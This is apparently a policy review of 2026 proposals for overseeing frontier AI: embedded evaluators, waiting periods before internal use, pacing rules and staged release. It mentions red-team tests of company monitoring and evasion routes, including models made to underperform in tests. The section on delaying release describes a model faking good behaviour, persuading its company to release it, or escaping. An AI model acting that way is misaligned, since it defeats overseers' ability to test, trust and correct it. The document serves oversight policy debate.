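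This depends on monitoring that works. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee.

The rules at the three leading companies still focus more on release than on internal use. OpenAI's framework covers important internal agents. But Anthropic has a 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model, so staff can use the model for weeks before the analysis is finished. Google DeepMind checks a new version after post-training, which could be before or after employees start using it.

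### Evaluators with desks

Outside evaluators can test a model before internal use only if they have access during training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

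This access would help most with a capability jump. An evaluator who first sees a model a week before launch has only that week to discover and measure the jump. An embedded evaluator could see scores rising from one checkpoint to the next and start building harder tests while training continues. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) points out that embedded evaluators can also speak directly to employees. They might therefore hear about strange behaviour that the tests weren't designed to detect.

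Anthropic has begun to keep its commitment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

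OpenAI's promises became less specific over time. On 12 September Sam Altman promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later the company said outside groups could assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, both of which had investigated the Hugging Face breach. The November agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, cover a first phase. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

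| Arrangement | What has started | What is still a promise or plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access, announced in October | Continuing access to future models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic named it as a current evaluator in October | At least $1 billion from each company over five years |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic named it as a current evaluator in October | – |
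| Hugging Face at Anthropic | Early discussions in October | Any evaluation work |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Signed agreements for a first phase, 16 November | Employee-level access, as Altman pledged |
| Google | Signed the Accord in September | Work with external auditors or evaluators |

### Early versions

Mythos Preview's behaviour and hacking ability changed so much between February and April that early tests clearly cannot replace later ones. This hardly weakens the case for early tests, because the early version is the one that matters when a company is deciding whether its staff may use a model. Evaluators could repeat the quick tests whenever the company replaces that version or widens the model's permissions, and save the slow tests for versions close to release.

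### Independence

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

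Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank supervisor works for a government agency with legal powers, and the bank cannot end the supervision when it becomes inconvenient. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can do little more than report what it finds. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would be much closer to bank supervisors.

Accenture's ties to Anthropic raise different questions about its independence. Its AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for this directly, although it says that pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In its October criteria,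 Anthropic warns against evaluators that depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but if its staff rely on Claude Code every day, it has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

The size of the payment is unclear. Constantin describes the $1 billion as a payment from Anthropic to Accenture, but Anthropic's announcement says each company expects to invest at least that much in building evaluation capacity. Constantin also contrasts the arrangement with European product assessment, where the assessors have no commercial stake in what they assess.

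METR, which works for companies without pay, has a better defence against the charge of capture. It published the weaknesses it found in both companies' monitoring, and it publicly doubted Anthropic's claim that its July models had not reached an early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have been less critical. But METR still needs the companies' permission to see the evidence, and often to publish it. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions in the October assessment of AI research were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is legitimate, and competition makes it a strong one, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot see.

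In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an outsider could verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Evaluators inside AI companies often lack an agreed rule like the one bank supervisors use to check a bank's capital. For now, these evaluators may be more useful for getting evidence published and developing methods than for certifying that a model is safe.

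### Small teams and security

Six people cannot watch every training run at a large AI company. METR also tests new models before release, reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports and investigates incidents. Placing six evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the Accord would take 36 people with rare skills. Money is probably not METR's main constraint, since it secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Accenture could supply more staff, but Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

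Permanent access also saves some work. Evaluators who already know a company's systems do not have to set up access to each new model from scratch, and they can check the company's own results instead of repeating every test. A small team could monitor training lightly and call in more people when scores jump.

More access means more ways for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that it called near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither incident revealed sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security.

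Both attacks occurred on METR's side, which favours having evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, as they now do at Anthropic. Confidential data can then stay on systems the developer already has to protect. An evaluator could still leak something deliberately, but so could any of the company's employees with access, and there are far more than six of them.

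## Could waiting periods or an agreed pace give evaluators more time?

An evaluator working inside Anthropic may spot a capability jump early, but cannot make the company wait for further study. Several 2026 proposals would make companies wait, either by keeping staff from using a new model for a fixed time or by slowing the research that produces new models. Fixed waits would probably help evaluators most, because the company could not use the model during those weeks anyway.

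### A wait before internal use

The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send an auditor each new checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. Staff could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a waiting period ends. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, since more capable models have problems that take longer to find. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a developer could not test one version and then use another.

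The waiting period would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If developers compared each checkpoint only with the one before it, they could make a large improvement in small steps and never have to wait. Training could continue during the wait, because a ban on training would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing and would let unused research ideas pile up. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

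Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei describes this wait and Anthropic's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026).

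A 14-day waiting period includes ten working days, about twice what outside evaluators have typically had. That is enough time for automated tests, and for METR to measure a time horizon if nothing goes badly wrong. A 60-day period includes about 43 working days, enough for a study with participants and some new tests. But a waiting period does not by itself give outside evaluators access to the model. In annawang's plan, the auditor receives a fingerprint and the developer does the testing, so outside evaluators would need a separate right of access. Amodei's proposed law would provide that access through embedded evaluators.

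A developer could evade either wait by having the new model debug training software and calling the work a security check. It could also understate the model's ability to avoid the rule. annawang would penalise that, but someone would first have to discover it, and quick tests can miss a jump in ability.

Waiting would slow research less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A straight line through the two results suggests that a one-year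 delay would take a wait of about six months:

60 + (365 − 126) ÷ ((126 − 37) ÷ (60 − 14)) ≈ 184 days

Two points are too few to fit a line reliably, and the forecasts behind them are very uncertain. For evaluators, though, the small effect on research is partly good news. They would get 60 days with every new model, and companies might accept the wait because it would affect their research so little.

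AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer gap, with companies using a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate a nine-month-old model would be about 10 points behind the newest one. Companies could still sell the newest model, so the public would probably get it before the companies' own researchers did. Auditors would have to look at what models were doing inside each company and decide whether that work counted as AI research.

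A nine-month rule could cover only a company's internal use, or outside users as well. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) makes this distinction for such rules in general. If the rule covered only internal use, a company could pay a contractor to do the research with a newer public model.

### Slowing the research itself

In the July 2026 letter, employees called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not propose a limit on its speed. Early signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *DW11's Shortform* (2026).

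The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counted more than 1,300 signatories and examined their reasoning. It found some evidence that companies are getting closer to fully automating AI research. The claims that full automation would be dangerous, and that pacing is the right response, rest more on qualitative arguments. IFP therefore proposes setting risk thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power to safety work or to serving customers.

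Most of IFP's 23 recommendations prepare for that decision. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and CAISI staff inside the companies. None of these measures gives evaluators more time, but a compulsory wait would achieve little if the government had too few testers to use it.

The AI Futures Project would go further and control how companies use their computing power. In one version, companies would have to devote at least 70% of it to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, and publish the results and most of the code. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this share to make its models stronger would have to give the results to its rivals. Companies might try to get around the 70% rule by buying back data that customers had generated with their models, so the plan also bans that.

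Limits on computing power would give evaluators more time between models but wouldn't guarantee them time with any particular model. elifland and romeo consider such limits about as good as rules on older models, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The limits would slow research immediately, while the rules on older models would have longer-term benefits.

AI Futures Project's preferred system in the long run is a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might cap it at, say, 1% a month. The project admits that this is enormously high. With three companies over 18 months, the total would be

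1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

If slower research stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the same monthly cap would allow a total risk of about 60%, so the cap would have to fall as the period grew longer.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that auditors can make such judgements yet. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies would press for approval, and Westover expects auditors to end up approving dangerous models. A fixed waiting period is much cruder, but an auditor only has to check that the time has passed.

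| Proposal | Who would enforce it | How a developer might evade it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 90 days before internal use | Auditor who holds the fingerprints; penalties in law | Understate the model's ability; call research safety testing |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | As above, or drop the promise |
| Only models at least nine months old for AI research | Auditors who see how staff use models | Pay outsiders to use newer models |
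| Fixed shares of computing power | Auditors who check the computing records | Buy back data that customers generated |
| Thresholds for automated research | Government, through incentives | Make models underperform in tests |
| Monthly limit on risk | Outside assessors and the government | Put pressure on the assessors |

### One company's promise and a rule for everyone

Suppose three companies are spaced two months apart. If only the leader waits 60 days before using each new model for research, and Gould and Bostock's estimate holds for a single company, the leader eventually loses about four months and both rivals catch up. If all three wait, they lose the same amount of time and stay in the same order. In the timing calculation, a rule that applied to every company would reduce the chance that a rival overtakes a company while it is testing. But removing that chance entirely added only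 1.4 weeks, so the required wait would probably help evaluators more than the reduced competition would.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks without a promise from anyone else to do the same. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He says the delay helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

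Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a voluntary delay sets a company back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another explained why a worried company might still refuse to stop alone. If it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it builds the most advanced AI, and 60% when a rival does, it will expect stopping to make the outlook worse. The problem is that every company can believe things will go better if it leads.

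Companies could try to agree on a waiting period, but Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The most obvious obstacle is antitrust law, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. A promise by rivals to hold back better products looks a lot like such an agreement, and good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A law that requires every company to wait avoids this problem because the companies don't have to make an agreement with each other.

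Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies design the rules at all. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that all the proposals in the September essay benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Like Gyges, Karpf points out that bank supervisors have government power behind them. Karpf expects that evaluators without such power would become like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. The evaluators would work beside AI company employees who have the same skills and far higher pay, and would eventually apply for jobs at the company.

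Amodei's November essay answers part of this by calling for compulsory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both releases and internal training. Under his proposal, states could also pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this part approvingly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The proposed powers would meet Karpf's demand for government force, but until Congress grants them, Anthropic decides how long its own waiting period lasts and which models it covers.

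### China and verification

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and AI Futures Project estimates the lead at about 4 to 8 months. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would shorten the lead by about four months, which is between half and all of the lead AI Futures Project estimates.

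The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. It also notes that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined state. Racing ahead could therefore give China a stronger model almost as soon as an American company had one, while a slower pace would leave time to improve security. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again.

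Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control much stronger systems, and a few more weeks of testing per model would not settle that question.

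A deal with China would also need verification, since each side would have a reason to cheat. The technical tools for this are not ready, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI for the research. Today, a treaty to stop training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools could let the data centres keep running for permitted work. IFP wants a government and industry consortium to develop such tools and build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

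Verification is much easier within one country. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules without new technology, and AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors would be enough. An American waiting period could therefore help evaluators years before an international agreement did.

### Project Glasswing

A staged release gives some users early access while most people wait. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, let about 160 organisations find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

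The programme had run for 63 days when general users got Claude Fable 5. It is unclear how many of the flaws found during it could only have been found with Mythos Preview, since older models with the same funding might have found many of them. The head start was also shorter than it looked, because the somewhat weaker GPT-5.5 went on sale after 16 days, and by mid-September anyone could download GLM-5.3.

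Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model during this time. Defenders outside the programme, including most small software projects, had to use weaker models while better-connected defenders patched their software. Independent researchers also lost time. Epoch AI's estimate of the jump came two days after the general release of Fable 5, so even two months was barely long enough for outsiders to measure it.

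### The case against delay

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a note published on an AI Futures Project blog in the summer of 2026, argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Its main argument is about AI that could seize power for itself or for a few people. Such a system would probably act after its release, but its goals would depend on the earlier model that built it inside the company. If that earlier model had bad goals, testing the successor just before release would be too late, because the successor might fake good behaviour, persuade the company to release it, or escape. A company in a race would also badly want to sell it.

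Delaying a release leaves the best AI in the hands of a few companies and officials, and gives everyone else less time to understand it, prepare for it or object to it. Outside safety researchers have to study weaker models, and the public waits longer for useful tools, which could include treatments for diseases. According to the note, sharing a model with selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release, because the public still does not learn what the model can do.

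Delay can also create the sudden jumps that evaluators fear. If a company that normally releases a model every three months withholds three and releases the fourth, the public gets a year of progress at once, even though the company's research advanced at its usual pace.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used METR's data to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were about five points ahead on average, which is roughly four months of progress if the scale resembles Epoch AI's and scores rise at the usual 14 points a year.

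The gap between internal use and public release may grow. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Yet it has paused general releases of new frontier models, and its 14-day wait lets staff use them for research long before the public sees them. But the company has also slowed development by delaying both pretraining and the full internal use of one model.

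The note's argument is tentative. It concedes that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term, particularly in biology, where defending against an attack may be harder than carrying one out. It also concedes that public release lets rivals use a model for their own research or train on its answers, which it describes as plausibly the biggest drawback. The note therefore recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. Waiting periods before internal use largely meet that condition.

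The argument is also much stronger against withholding a model for months than against testing it for three weeks. Companies can publish test results while they hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Published results are a poor substitute for letting people use the model, but they reduce the surprise for the public.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes adding a condition to Amodei's waiting period that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the reasoning: letting a model build a stronger one is even riskier than releasing it to the public, so a company that is not ready to risk releasing a model should not use it to build a stronger one.

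That ranking does not hold for every model. A model may be dangerous mainly because customers would use it to break into computers, which the company's own researchers are much less likely to do. Patel's rule would also give companies a reason to rush their launches, since each extra day of testing before release would delay their own research by a day. Unless the law also set a minimum period for this testing, evaluators could have less time before release, though they could also have far more evidence from public use before the model started building its successor.
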